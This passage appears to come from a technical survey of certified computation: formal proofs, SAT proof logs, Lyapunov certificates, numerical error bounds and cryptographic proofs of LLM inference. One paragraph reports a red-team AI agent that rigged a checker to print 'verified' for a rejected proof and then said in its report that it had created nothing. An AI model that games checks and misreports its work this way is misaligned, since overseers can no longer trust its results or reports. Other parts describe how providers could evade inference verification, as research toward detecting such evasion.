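So far, the evidence supports the advocates on software but doesn't settle their larger claim. Agents have written proofs about real programs that would once have taken years to write. No comparable result exists for an AI system acting in the open world, although engineers can certify some narrower properties of physical control systems, such as stability.

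Proof certificates may not add anything to ordinary formal proofs. A proof in Lean is already data that a small kernel can check, and it can cover a single answer as easily as all inputs. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, interviews Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, who notes that users can export such proofs and check them with several independent programs. Using several programs helps because proof checkers have had flaws of their own. On this view, certificates and formal proofs differ mainly in habit and convenience, and people will choose whichever tools are easier to use. The software projects of 2026 fit this view well, since most used existing proof assistants and verification tools.

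The logical point is correct, but the difference in effort can be large. A few lines of code can check whether one timetable from an AI system is valid. A proof that the AI system always produces valid timetables would have to cover a neural network with billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to write one.

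## From 1998: certified results in scientific computation

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the *Kepler conjecture* that depended on computer calculations too long for anyone to check by hand. The conjecture, which Johannes Kepler stated in 1611, is that no packing of equal balls fills more of space than the usual stack of oranges, which fills about 74%. The referees confirmed many steps but could not check all of them, and the full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

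Hales decided to have a proof assistant check everything. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the result, which the team completed in 2014. The argument reduces every possible better packing to one of 18,762 graphs, which describe how balls might lie around a central one. It then rules the graphs out with 43,078 linear programs. An ordinary solver found multipliers like those in the bakery example, and the proof assistant HOL Light checked them in about 15 hours. The slowest part was proving nearly a thousand inequalities involving square roots and arctangents. The team split them into more than 23,000 smaller ones, which took about 5,000 processor-hours to prove.

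While formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors and one serious one. The formal proof follows a revised argument, so it does not establish that the 1998 version was free of errors. It also uses two proof assistants, and one statement had to be translated between them by hand. Hales and colleagues consider that translation the most likely place for a remaining mistake.

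### Numbers with guaranteed bounds

Each of those inequalities concerns infinitely many points, while a computer calculates with rounded numbers. The usual *floating-point* format keeps about 16 digits, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ therefore gives 0, although subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. The output doesn't show how large the error is, so a floating-point result is not evidence by itself.

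*Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with an interval that contains it, such as [3.14, 3.15] for π. To add two intervals, the program adds their lower ends and rounds down, then adds their upper ends and rounds up. Other operations work similarly, so the final interval always contains the exact result.

This can also prove that an equation has a solution. Suppose an ordinary calculation suggests that x² = 2 has a solution between 1.4 and 1.5. Let f(x) = x² − 2. At the midpoint, 1.45, f is 0.1025. Its slope is 2x, which lies in [2.8, 3] on the whole interval. Going left from 1.45, f therefore reaches zero after a distance of at least 0.1025/3 and at most 0.1025/2.8. The *interval Newton test* computes where that is:

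1.45 − 0.1025/[2.8, 3] ≈ [1.4134, 1.4158]

This interval lies inside [1.4, 1.5], where the bounds on the slope hold, so f reaches zero there. Since f only increases, the equation has exactly one solution between 1.4 and 1.5. A program that keeps four decimals would round outward to [1.4133, 1.4159], and a second test starting from that interval gives one less than a millionth wide.

Intervals can also be too wide to be useful. Hales and colleagues give the example of x − arctan(x) for x between 1 and 2. Subtracting the interval for arctan(x) from [1, 2] gives [−0.11, 1.22], which doesn't show whether the difference is always positive. The interval is this wide because the method treats the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values. Using the function's value and slope at 1.5 and a bound on how fast the slope changes, they get [0.108, 0.927], which shows that the difference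 is always positive.

The trusted base includes the computer's arithmetic. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) lists its assumptions unusually clearly: every basic operation must return the nearest representable number, and the computer must not regroup operations or merge a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step. The trusted base also includes the program. *Directed Wada cascade in systems with discrete scale invariance* (2026) states that its code has not been formally verified, so its certificates depend on the program being correct. Hales's team avoided both dependencies by doing all the arithmetic inside HOL Light, which was much slower.

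### Theorems about differential equations

In 1963 Edward Lorenz studied three short equations that form a very simplified model of moving air. He conjectured that they have a *strange attractor*, a set that nearby paths approach without ever settling into a repeating pattern. Proving this was the fourteenth problem on Stephen Smale's list.

Chaotic equations are especially hard for interval methods. In Lorenz's system, small differences grow by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time on average, so an interval soon becomes too wide to be useful. Warwick Tucker solved the problem around 2000. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), he used Euler's method, which follows a curve in many short straight steps, with interval bounds on the error. He followed small pieces of a plane only until they returned to the plane, and split any that grew too large. Paths can take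 arbitrarily long to pass one point where the motion stops, so he handled the region around it algebraically. *Statistical properties of Lorenz like flows, recent developments and perspectives* notes that he proved that the attractor is robust, meaning that it survives small changes to the equations.

Newer proofs often start with an approximate solution and show that an exact one must be close by. *Blow-up for energy supercritical defocusing nonlinear Schrödinger equations* (2026) proves that certain waves become infinitely strong in a finite time, although the equation has a term that tends to spread them out. Part of the proof looks for a point that a certain map leaves in place. The decisive inequality is

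Y + E + Zρ < ρ

Here Y bounds how far the computed map moves the approximate solution, Z bounds how much it stretches distances, and E bounds how far it differs from the true map. If the inequality holds, the true map sends every point within distance ρ of the approximation to a point also within that distance, so an exact solution must lie there too. The proof uses 896-bit numbers, about 270 decimal digits, because larger rounding errors would have made the inequality fail.

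An untrusted AI system could supply the approximation, but others need all the evidence to repeat the check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can become infinite in finite time without an outside force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the proof came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but the numerical part was still unreleased.

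### Ruling out every case

Other results depend on a search through a finite but enormous number of cases. Researchers often translate such a problem into a formula with true-or-false variables and give it to a *SAT solver*, which looks for values that make the formula true. Anyone can check these values by substituting them into the formula. If no such values exist, the solver has to produce another kind of certificate.

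Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses an example with four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values of x and y satisfy all four lines. The solver's log adds a fifth line, "x", with a hint to use lines 1 and 2. The checker assumes x is false. Line 1 then forces y to be true, which makes line 2 fail, so x must be true. The last step is a contradiction, with a hint to use lines 5, 3 and 4. Line 5 makes x true, and line 3 then forces y to be true, which makes line 4 fail. The checker can be a small program because it only follows hints and doesn't search.

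This format is called LRAT. An older one, DRAT, omits the hints, so the checker has to find the relevant lines itself. Both formats allow steps that do not follow from earlier lines but cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. For example, if two groups are interchangeable, the solver may put one item in the first group without considering the second.

The best-known DRAT proof concerns *Pythagorean triples*, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains all three numbers of a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that the numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. In the solutions they examined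 for 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are always in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are always in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't be added to either group.

Proving this for every possible split took about 35,000 processor-hours. They divided the problem into a million parts and solved them on 800 processor cores in two days. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided the problem. With it, anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. The trusted base includes the program that turned the question into a formula, but that program has only 19 lines.

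SAT logs are awkward for arguments that involve counting. *VeriPB*, another format, works with inequalities between whole numbers and lets the solver add them, divide them and round. This closes the gap in the earlier example of the hall with five overlapping talks, where multipliers alone could prove only that the total is at most 2.5. For any three talks, adding the three pairwise limits gives

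2(x + y + z) ≤ 3

So x + y + z is at most 1.5, and since it is a whole number, it is at most 1. Combining these limits for every three talks among four gives a limit of 4/3 for the four, which rounds down to 1. The same step for all five talks gives 5/4, which also rounds down to 1. The whole proof takes 16 such steps.

*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced VIPR, a certificate format for *integer programs*, which are linear programs with whole-number variables. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains that VIPR allows only three kinds of step: adding up constraints, rounding, and splitting into cases, such as x ≤ 3 or x ≥ 4.

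### What logging and checking cost

The extra time that certification takes depends on the type of solver. For SAT, *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking an LRAT log can now take less time than solving. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports that the overhead of VIPR certificates is no more than the solving time. For clingo, a solver for logical rules, Philipp measured about 16% extra time for writing the log.

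Checking is much slower for *MaxSAT*, in which the solver cannot always satisfy every condition and looks for the smallest total penalty for violating some. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) found that writing a VeriPB log added 19% to the solving time in the median case, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. Checking took a median of 43 times the solving time, and the checker finished 485 of 695 logs within its limits of ten hours and 64 gigabytes of memory. The paper describes checking as too slow for practical use, though hints like those in LRAT might help.

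Where checking is fast, people can use solvers that nobody has reviewed. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI agent write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of problems, at an average cost of $37. One of them recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and simply counts the rows. A formally verified checker tests each answer. The solvers were on average 12 times faster than the best of four earlier competition winners, or 5 times faster including checking time. A general solver built from more than a hundred of them won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

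Checkers for these logs have had bugs too. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote verified checkers for several formats and compared them with existing tools. The widely used checker drat-trim treats numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it reads −010 as −8 and accepts a false proof. A companion program accepts a final contradiction without any justification. The agents also found wrong answers from solvers. In one case, the solver z3 was given a set B that contains 0 and is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}. It reported that the union of B with itself cannot have four elements, although it does when B is {0, 1, 2, 3}.

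The verified checkers rejected every false certificate in Philipp's tests, but the unverified code around them was vulnerable. One AI agent, which Philipp had told to attack the project, changed the function that prints the verdict so that, when a certain setting was on, the checker printed "verified" for a proof it had rejected. The program still passed formal verification because the proofs did not cover the printing. In its report, the agent said it had created nothing.

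A valid log can also belong to the wrong problem. The solver Sundance ignores commands that withdraw earlier conditions. It therefore found a contradiction with a withdrawn condition, and Philipp's checker accepted the log because the log correctly refuted the problem that Sundance had passed on. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original input. Even then, the input must describe the intended problem. *RPX* (2026) certifies how an AI agent's reformulation of an integer program relates to the original program, but not that the original program matches what a user asked for in words.

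### Certificates that a system settles

Engineers want to know that a controlled system, such as a drone or a power converter, returns to its target after a disturbance. Simulations can check only some of the possible starting points, but a *Lyapunov function* covers a whole region of them. It assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that falls along every path. V is like the energy of a ball rolling with friction to the bottom of a bowl.

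Let x be a machine's distance from its target, with x′ its rate of change. Left alone, the machine follows x′ = x³ and drifts away. A controller adds −x, so that x′ = x³ − x. Take V = x². Its rate of change is

V′ = 2x · x′ = −2x²(1 − x²)

This is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1 and is not zero. For |x| ≤ 0.9, the bracket is at least 0.19, so V shrinks at a rate of at least 38% of its current value per unit of time, and the machine approaches its target. The proof does not require solving the equation for x. The region matters because at x = 2 the rate of change is 8 − 2 = 6, and the machine keeps moving away from its target.

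Finding V is harder when there are more variables. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that engineers used to design V by hand from the physics of the system. Now they often train a neural network to supply it, sometimes together with a second network that acts as the controller. A checker searches for a state where V fails to fall. If it finds one, training continues with that state as a new example. This repeats until the checker proves that no such state exists.

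In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of states into regions and is linear in each. Their program lists the regions and tests each one against the exact equations of motion. They also prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network.

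The number of variables is the main obstacle. With one layer of 100 ReLU units, there can be 101 regions for one variable, 5,051 for two and about 1.3 billion for six. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane already has six variables: two for its position, one for its tilt, and a speed for each of these. Most published examples of full certification have about six variables or fewer. Some methods avoid listing every region, and others certify large systems by combining certificates for similar parts, such as the cars in a convoy. All of these methods are still far from certifying a general-purpose robot that learns from camera images.

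Rounding can also invalidate a certificate for a network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that many verification tools prove properties of a network with exact arithmetic, while the network in use rounds its numbers. Rounding can also cause errors in the certifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network whose two weights are about 10⁻³⁸ and −10⁻³⁸. An unverified certifier calculated that the difference between the network's outputs never changes, because the numbers were too small for the certifier's arithmetic. The network's decision actually changes when the input changes sign.

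### Errors in arithmetic, discretisation and the model of nature

Suppose a drug leaves a patient's blood according to the equation x′ = −x, where x is the fraction still present and time is in hours. An AI system simulates one hour with ten steps of Euler's method. Each step multiplies x by 0.9, so the result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.3487.

Interval arithmetic can certify every digit of that number, but the equation's solution is about 0.3679, because the drug leaves continuously rather than in ten jumps. The difference is the *discretisation error*, and a certificate can cover it if someone bounds it. Here each step adds an error of at most 0.005, and later steps only shrink that error, so the solution lies between 0.3486 and 0.3987.

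The equation may still be wrong for this patient. If the patient's body removes the drug at a rate of 0.8 per hour instead of 1, about 0.449 is left, well outside the certified interval. The error is in the model, so only blood tests could reveal it.

Learned solvers make the discretisation error harder to bound. A *physics-informed neural network* is trained until its output nearly satisfies the equation at selected points, rather than stepping through time on a grid. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* that this rules out the usual way of controlling the error, refining the grid. They prove bounds on the output's distance from the true solution, given the amount by which it misses the equation. How large that distance can be depends heavily on the equation. If the output starts at the right value and misses x′ = −x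 by at most 0.01 at all times, it is never more than 0.01 from the solution. For x′ = x, the same miss can lead to an error of 220 after ten units of time, when the solution itself is about 22,000.

In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) use interval arithmetic to compute such bounds for trained networks and ordinary differential equations, including some whose solutions become infinite. Their certificate covers rounding and the network's failure to satisfy the equation exactly, but not errors in the equation itself.

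The same is true when engineers estimate a machine's equations from measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) first fits a model of the motion to recorded data, then searches for a controller and a Lyapunov function. Its proof applies to the fitted model. Extending the proof to the real system requires a bound on the difference between the two, and measurements can support such a bound only under further assumptions, for example about how abruptly the motion can change between measured points.

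Even a correct theorem about a standard equation may not describe what happens in nature. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth external force can produce infinite speeds in finite time. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that a real fluid would stop following the equations long before its speed became infinite.

A user who receives a simulation from an AI system can ask for bounds on the rounding and discretisation errors and have a checker confirm them. This rules out a result that looks plausible only because the step size was too large. The user still has to judge the equations, starting values and measured constants separately, preferably against data that the AI system did not have.

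Many forecasts do not come from stated equations. If a network trained on past weather predicts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, there is no exact solution to compare it with, and we cannot tell from tomorrow's weather whether 70% was right. We can check whether it rains on about 70% of the many days given that forecast, as it should. The result is useful evidence about the network, but it may become less reliable when the climate or the season changes.

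## From 2017: proofs that a named model gave an answer

A neural network's forecast may have no exact solution to compare it with, but the network itself is a fixed calculation that combines the input with millions or billions of stored numbers, called *weights*. A provider can prove that it carried out this calculation. Such a proof would help anyone who uses a language model over the internet, because they see only the reply. The provider may have switched to a cheaper model while its servers were busy, or an attacker may have changed the reply in transit.

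*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the reply, x is the prompt, W is the model's weights, to which the provider has published a commitment, and r is a random seed. Language models usually pick each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely candidates, and the seed determines these picks. If the provider could choose the seed, it could generate a thousand replies, deliver the one it liked best, and still give a valid proof that the model had produced it. Sable therefore derives the seed from a number that the client supplies.

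Like any proof of a run, such a proof can be valid even if the reply is false. It can also be valid if someone tampered with the weights before the provider committed to them. The proof lets the user link the reply to whatever people know about the committed model. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. A commitment would let them confirm this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions checking whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

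### Turning a network into whole-number arithmetic

In 2017, Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg built SafetyNets, an early system of this kind. They applied the sum-check protocol to networks with three or four layers that recognised handwritten digits and speech. Sum-check handles only additions and multiplications, so between layers they squared each number instead of using the usual step, which sets negative numbers to zero.

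Nearly all of today's language models are *transformers*, which are harder to adapt. Most of their computation is matrix multiplication, but it also includes steps such as *softmax*, which uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

To prove a run of a transformer, the provider first replaces fractions with whole numbers. Suppose it stores everything in units of 1/128. The weights 0.37 and 0.20 become 47 and 26, and the inputs 0.3 and 0.7 become 38 and 90. Multiplying and adding gives

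47 × 38 + 26 × 90 = 4,126

This result is in units of 1/128², so the program divides it by 128 and rounds down to 32, which stands for 0.25. The exact answer is 0.251.

The prover must also show that it rounded correctly. It supplies the result, 32, and the remainder, 30, and the verifier confirms that 4,126 = 128 × 32 + 30. The remainder must lie between 0 and 127, because otherwise the prover could claim 31 with a remainder of 158.

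A *lookup table* enforces this condition. The table contains the numbers 0 to 127, and the prover shows that every remainder is in it. If the remainders are 30, 30 and 94, the prover reports that it used entry 30 twice and entry 94 once. The verifier picks a random Z and checks that

1/(Z − 30) + 1/(Z − 30) + 1/(Z − 94) = 2/(Z − 30) + 1/(Z − 94)

The left side has one term for each remainder, and the right side has one for each table entry used. A false remainder of 158 would add 1/(Z − 158) to the left side. No table entry could match it, so the two sides would differ at almost every Z. For softmax, the table pairs each possible score with its rounded exponential.

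The matrix products take comparatively little computation to prove. Each entry of a product is a sum, so the sum-check protocol, like Freivalds' test, can verify the whole product with far less work than multiplying the matrices would take.

All this arithmetic is modulo a prime p, and a small prime makes the prover faster. But different numbers can have the same remainder, which a prover could exploit. For example, 4,126 and 86 are the same modulo 101. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of every number to prevent this. The counts of table entries have the same problem, since a false entry used exactly p times would count as zero. Solberg reports 108 billion lookups in a proof of 4,096 tokens, about 50 times p, so Sable splits them into 103 groups with separate counts.

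### What a full proof costs

In 2025 Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, proved runs of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). A proof took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Newer systems use graphics chips (GPUs) and handle models more than a hundred times larger. The table gives figures that Solberg collected, each for a single GPU:

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Time to prove | Time per token |
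|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 392 ms |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 9 ms |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 23 ms |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 24 ms |

Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 16 billion. That makes FlashProve's time per token less surprising. Per parameter used, FlashProve is about as fast as Sable is on Qwen2.5. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM by this measure, though it runs on a newer GPU and, unlike zkLLM, does not hide the weights.

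Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself, or about 90 times as long as a run with faster, widely used software. For FlashProve, Pogorelec gives an overhead of about 72 times, rising to 94 at the heaviest load. The zkVM Jolt has an overhead of roughly 10,000 times. Much of the difference probably comes from proving matrix products directly instead of proving each processor instruction. At rental prices, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

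FlashProve's proofs are 18.8 MB each, and checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Proofs this large and slow to check would be impractical for every message in a chat, but an auditor could manage them.

FlashProve proves less about a reply than Sable does. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the most likely continuation of a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choice of tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the rule for when to stop.

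Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, so anyone can recompute the commitment. FlashProve hides the weights. The model's provider spends about 39 minutes committing to a model and can then use that commitment for roughly 16 million requests.

Anthropic and its academic partners also proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. According to Pogorelec, they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. They supply a slow verifier written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug in the prover would not affect soundness, but it could leak the weights.

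Some other published figures need more caution. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs of 3.6 KB for each part of a layer, but it measures complete layers only up to a width of 128 and extrapolates its figures for GPT-2. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company Attestable labels its speed figures as alpha results.

### The proved model is not quite the original

Rounding to whole numbers changes the model. Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5 with the original on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and the two chose the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. An ordinary 8-bit version, which many providers would serve, agreed with the original at 95.5%. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick agreed with its original at 93.2% of positions in one set of texts and 90.6% in another.

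The loss on tests was smaller. Sable's version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the original scored 83.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 88.0% and 88.6%. Greater precision in the part of the calculation that relates tokens to each other would recover about a third of the lost predictive accuracy, but Solberg estimates that proving would take 30% to 68% longer.

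A model's behaviour can change much more than its score does. On GSM8K, a newer model, Qwen3-32B, began 92 of its 1,319 answers in a conversational, step-by-step style. The whole-number version did so in 527, but scored only 1.7 points lower. An evaluator who wants to rely on these proofs should therefore test the whole-number version, because safety test results for the original may not apply to it.

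The provider also has to serve this version to its customers. Solberg's serving software generates a single reply as fast as a common 8-bit system, but is about a fifth slower when it generates 32 at once.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. The common format bf16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256. Chips usually keep more digits while adding, which reduces the differences but doesn't eliminate them.

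A GPU splits long sums among many processing units. The split depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the GPU is handling together, so the same model can give slightly different numbers on two chips, or on one chip at different times. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ.

Sable and FlashProve avoid the problem by proving a calculation done in whole numbers, where the order of additions does not change the result. A method that checks the original floating-point run needs a tolerance. Honest providers fail the check if the tolerance is too tight, and a calculation that takes less computation may pass if it is too loose.

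### Proving a random part of the run

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) sets the tolerance by calculating how much rounding error each operation can cause. While the model runs as usual, the software records the numbers that pass between blocks of the calculation. The provider commits to these numbers, and a hash then selects random blocks to prove. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within the allowed error. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, errors do not build up from one layer to the next. No block failed in 3.8 million tests on honest runs.

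The number of samples depends on how much cheating the user will tolerate. If half of the work is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. For the same probability of missing errors in a tenth of the work, the user needs 691 checks. Song needs separate samples for three kinds of check, so the totals are 315 and 2,073, and the proof for the stricter setting takes about 6.6 times as many resources.

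With the default setting of one half, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, affect much more than that. But ignoring the parts of a long text that have little influence may change the output no more than normal rounding does. In tests on a small model with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, this could save at most 34% to 55% of the computation.

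Sampling is not yet faster in practice. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to prove a run of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far longer than Sable takes for 4,096 tokens of a model about 50 times larger. However, Song's proofs are also designed to hide the weights and the provider's private instructions to the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves random layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters, but its prototype isn't zero-knowledge and uses test settings that could let whoever generated those settings forge proofs.

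### Opening random paths

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) do without the succinct proof in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The provider builds a hash tree over all the values that the network's units (*neurons*) produced during the run, and sends the root to the verifier. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and asks for its value and the values that feed into it. It uses the committed weights to check that these inputs produce the neuron's value. It then picks one of the inputs at random and checks it the same way, moving back layer by layer until it reaches the user's prompt.

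The verifier follows a path because checking neurons at random would miss too many wrong outputs. In the paper's experiments, the traces of different models usually diverged only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the final output was wrong. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at an input that the provider cannot change.

This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the guarantee is weaker. Anchuri and colleagues argue that the method detects a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one. They base this on experiments with an image classifier and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They tried several ways of forging a trace, including searching for false values that would pass. All of them failed, but a cleverer method might succeed. The opened values also reveal information about the model.

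Another protocol is for a user who queries two providers, at least one of them honest. If the replies differ, the user compares the two traces at the halfway point and keeps halving the remaining range to find the first step where they disagree. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, and the user then checks only that one step. Two honest runs must match exactly, so ordinary floating-point arithmetic could cause false disputes.

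### Running the model again

A verifier who has the weights can re-run some requests. This is quicker than producing the original reply, because the verifier already knows all the tokens and can process them together instead of one after another. The provider can send *fingerprints*, which are short summaries of values inside the network, so that there is less data to compare. TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. It bases its tolerance for mismatches on measurements of how much honest runs differ across hardware.

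The verifier also needs the full prompt and, for some methods, the random seed. Song points out that when a company keeps its model secret, its customers don't have the weights, hidden instructions or seeds. An auditor with access to them could do the verification, but the customers would have to trust the auditor.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) combines fingerprints of the model's output scores with protocols designed to protect privacy. In February 2026 its method was about 15 times faster than the best full proof for a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but its guarantees were somewhat weaker. The newer full proofs have probably removed that speed advantage.

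Sampling works well against a provider that cheats often. If one reply in 20 comes from the wrong model, 100 random re-runs have a 0.6% chance of missing every wrong reply. Sampling works badly against an attacker who changes a single reply, for example to insert a flaw into code. If the verifier re-runs 1% of requests, that attacker escapes 99% of the time. Sampling within each reply may not help either, because the attacker can run the whole model honestly and then change a few tokens. Song explicitly excludes this case from the method's guarantee.

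### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can cover every request with little overhead. A secure chip encrypts its memory so that the server's owner cannot read or alter a running program. It also hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user checks this signature, called an *attestation*, and compares the hash with that of the expected software. The model can run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and no tolerance is necessary because nobody compares the numbers.

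The trusted base is much larger than for a proof. It includes the manufacturer, the chip's built-in software and everything the attested program does. noze notes that NVIDIA excludes some attacks from the protection its H100 chip offers. In October 2025 the TEE.fail researchers connected inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted keys used to sign attestations. They could then run AI models without the protection and still produce attestations that looked valid. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a provider that owns its servers has.

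| Method | What the user relies on | Extra cost | What a cheat could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | Cryptography and the verifier's code | About 40 to 95 times the run | Leave out whatever the claim omits, such as the end of a reply in FlashProve |
| Proof of random blocks | The same, plus correct bounds on rounding | Grows with the number of samples | Skip almost half the work at the default setting |
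| Random paths through the trace | Experiments showing that other models leave different traces | Milliseconds | Make small changes, or find a better way to forge traces |
| Re-running a sample | A verifier with the weights and the full prompts | Depends on the share of requests re-run | Alter a few important replies |
| Secure hardware | The manufacturer, the attested software and the physical security of the server | Small | Run any model after extracting the signing keys |

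## From 2020: proofs that a learned model is close to the best

A proof that a particular model produced an answer is not evidence that the model is good. Suppose a clinic pays a company to train a model that predicts from a blood test which patients have a disease. The company trains it on a large dataset that the clinic doesn't have. Even if the company proves that it carried out the promised training, the model may predict poorly because the data were skewed or the training went badly. The clinic therefore needs evidence of how well the trained model predicts.

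Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) formally defined this problem as *PAC verification* in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. The definition starts from a distribution D of labelled examples (x, y). In the clinic example, x is a random patient's blood test and y records whether that patient is ill. The *error* of a model h is the probability that its prediction h(x) differs from y. A *hypothesis class* H is the set of models under consideration, such as all the networks that a particular design allows.

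In PAC learning, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a model h for which

error(h) ≤ (smallest error in H) + ε

In PAC verification, a verifier with its own random examples from D exchanges messages with an untrusted prover, then either accepts a model or rejects. If the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier must accept a model that satisfies the inequality. Whatever the prover does, the probability that the verifier accepts a model that violates the inequality must be at most δ. The method is worthwhile if the verifier needs much less data than it would need to learn a model itself, or data that is easier to get.

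### Measuring one model and ruling out the others

The verifier can easily estimate the proposed model's error from fresh examples. By Hoeffding's bound, the error rate on m examples differs from the true error rate by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). For t = 0.05 and 99% confidence, 1,060 examples are enough, however large the model is.

Suppose the measured error is 15%. That may be excellent if the disease is hard to predict from blood, or poor if another model in H has an error of 2%. To know which, the verifier needs evidence that no model in H does much better, and H may contain infinitely many models. Proving that a timetable is the cheapest poses the same difficulty. If the clinic knew that H contained a perfect model, measuring the error would be enough, because the smallest error in H would be zero.

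### A certificate that every threshold makes mistakes

For some classes of models, there is a short certificate that every model in the class has a large error. Suppose each model predicts illness if a blood marker, with values from 0 to 1, is at least some threshold t. Suppose also that 10% of all patients are ill with a marker below 0.5, and another 10% are healthy with a marker of 0.5 or more. If t is 0.5 or more, the model misclassifies everyone in the first group as healthy, and if t is lower, it misclassifies everyone in the second group as ill. Every model therefore has an error of at least 10%.

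The certificate consists of the dividing point, 0.5, and the claimed share, 10%. The verifier estimates the two shares from its own examples. The certificate isn't tight, because the threshold 0.5 has an error of 20% and the certificate cannot rule out another threshold with an error of 11%. In general, if the best threshold has error ℓ, some certificate of this kind proves a lower bound of ℓ/2, and sometimes no such certificate proves a higher one. In those cases, the verifier can confirm only that a model's error is at most about twice the smallest possible.

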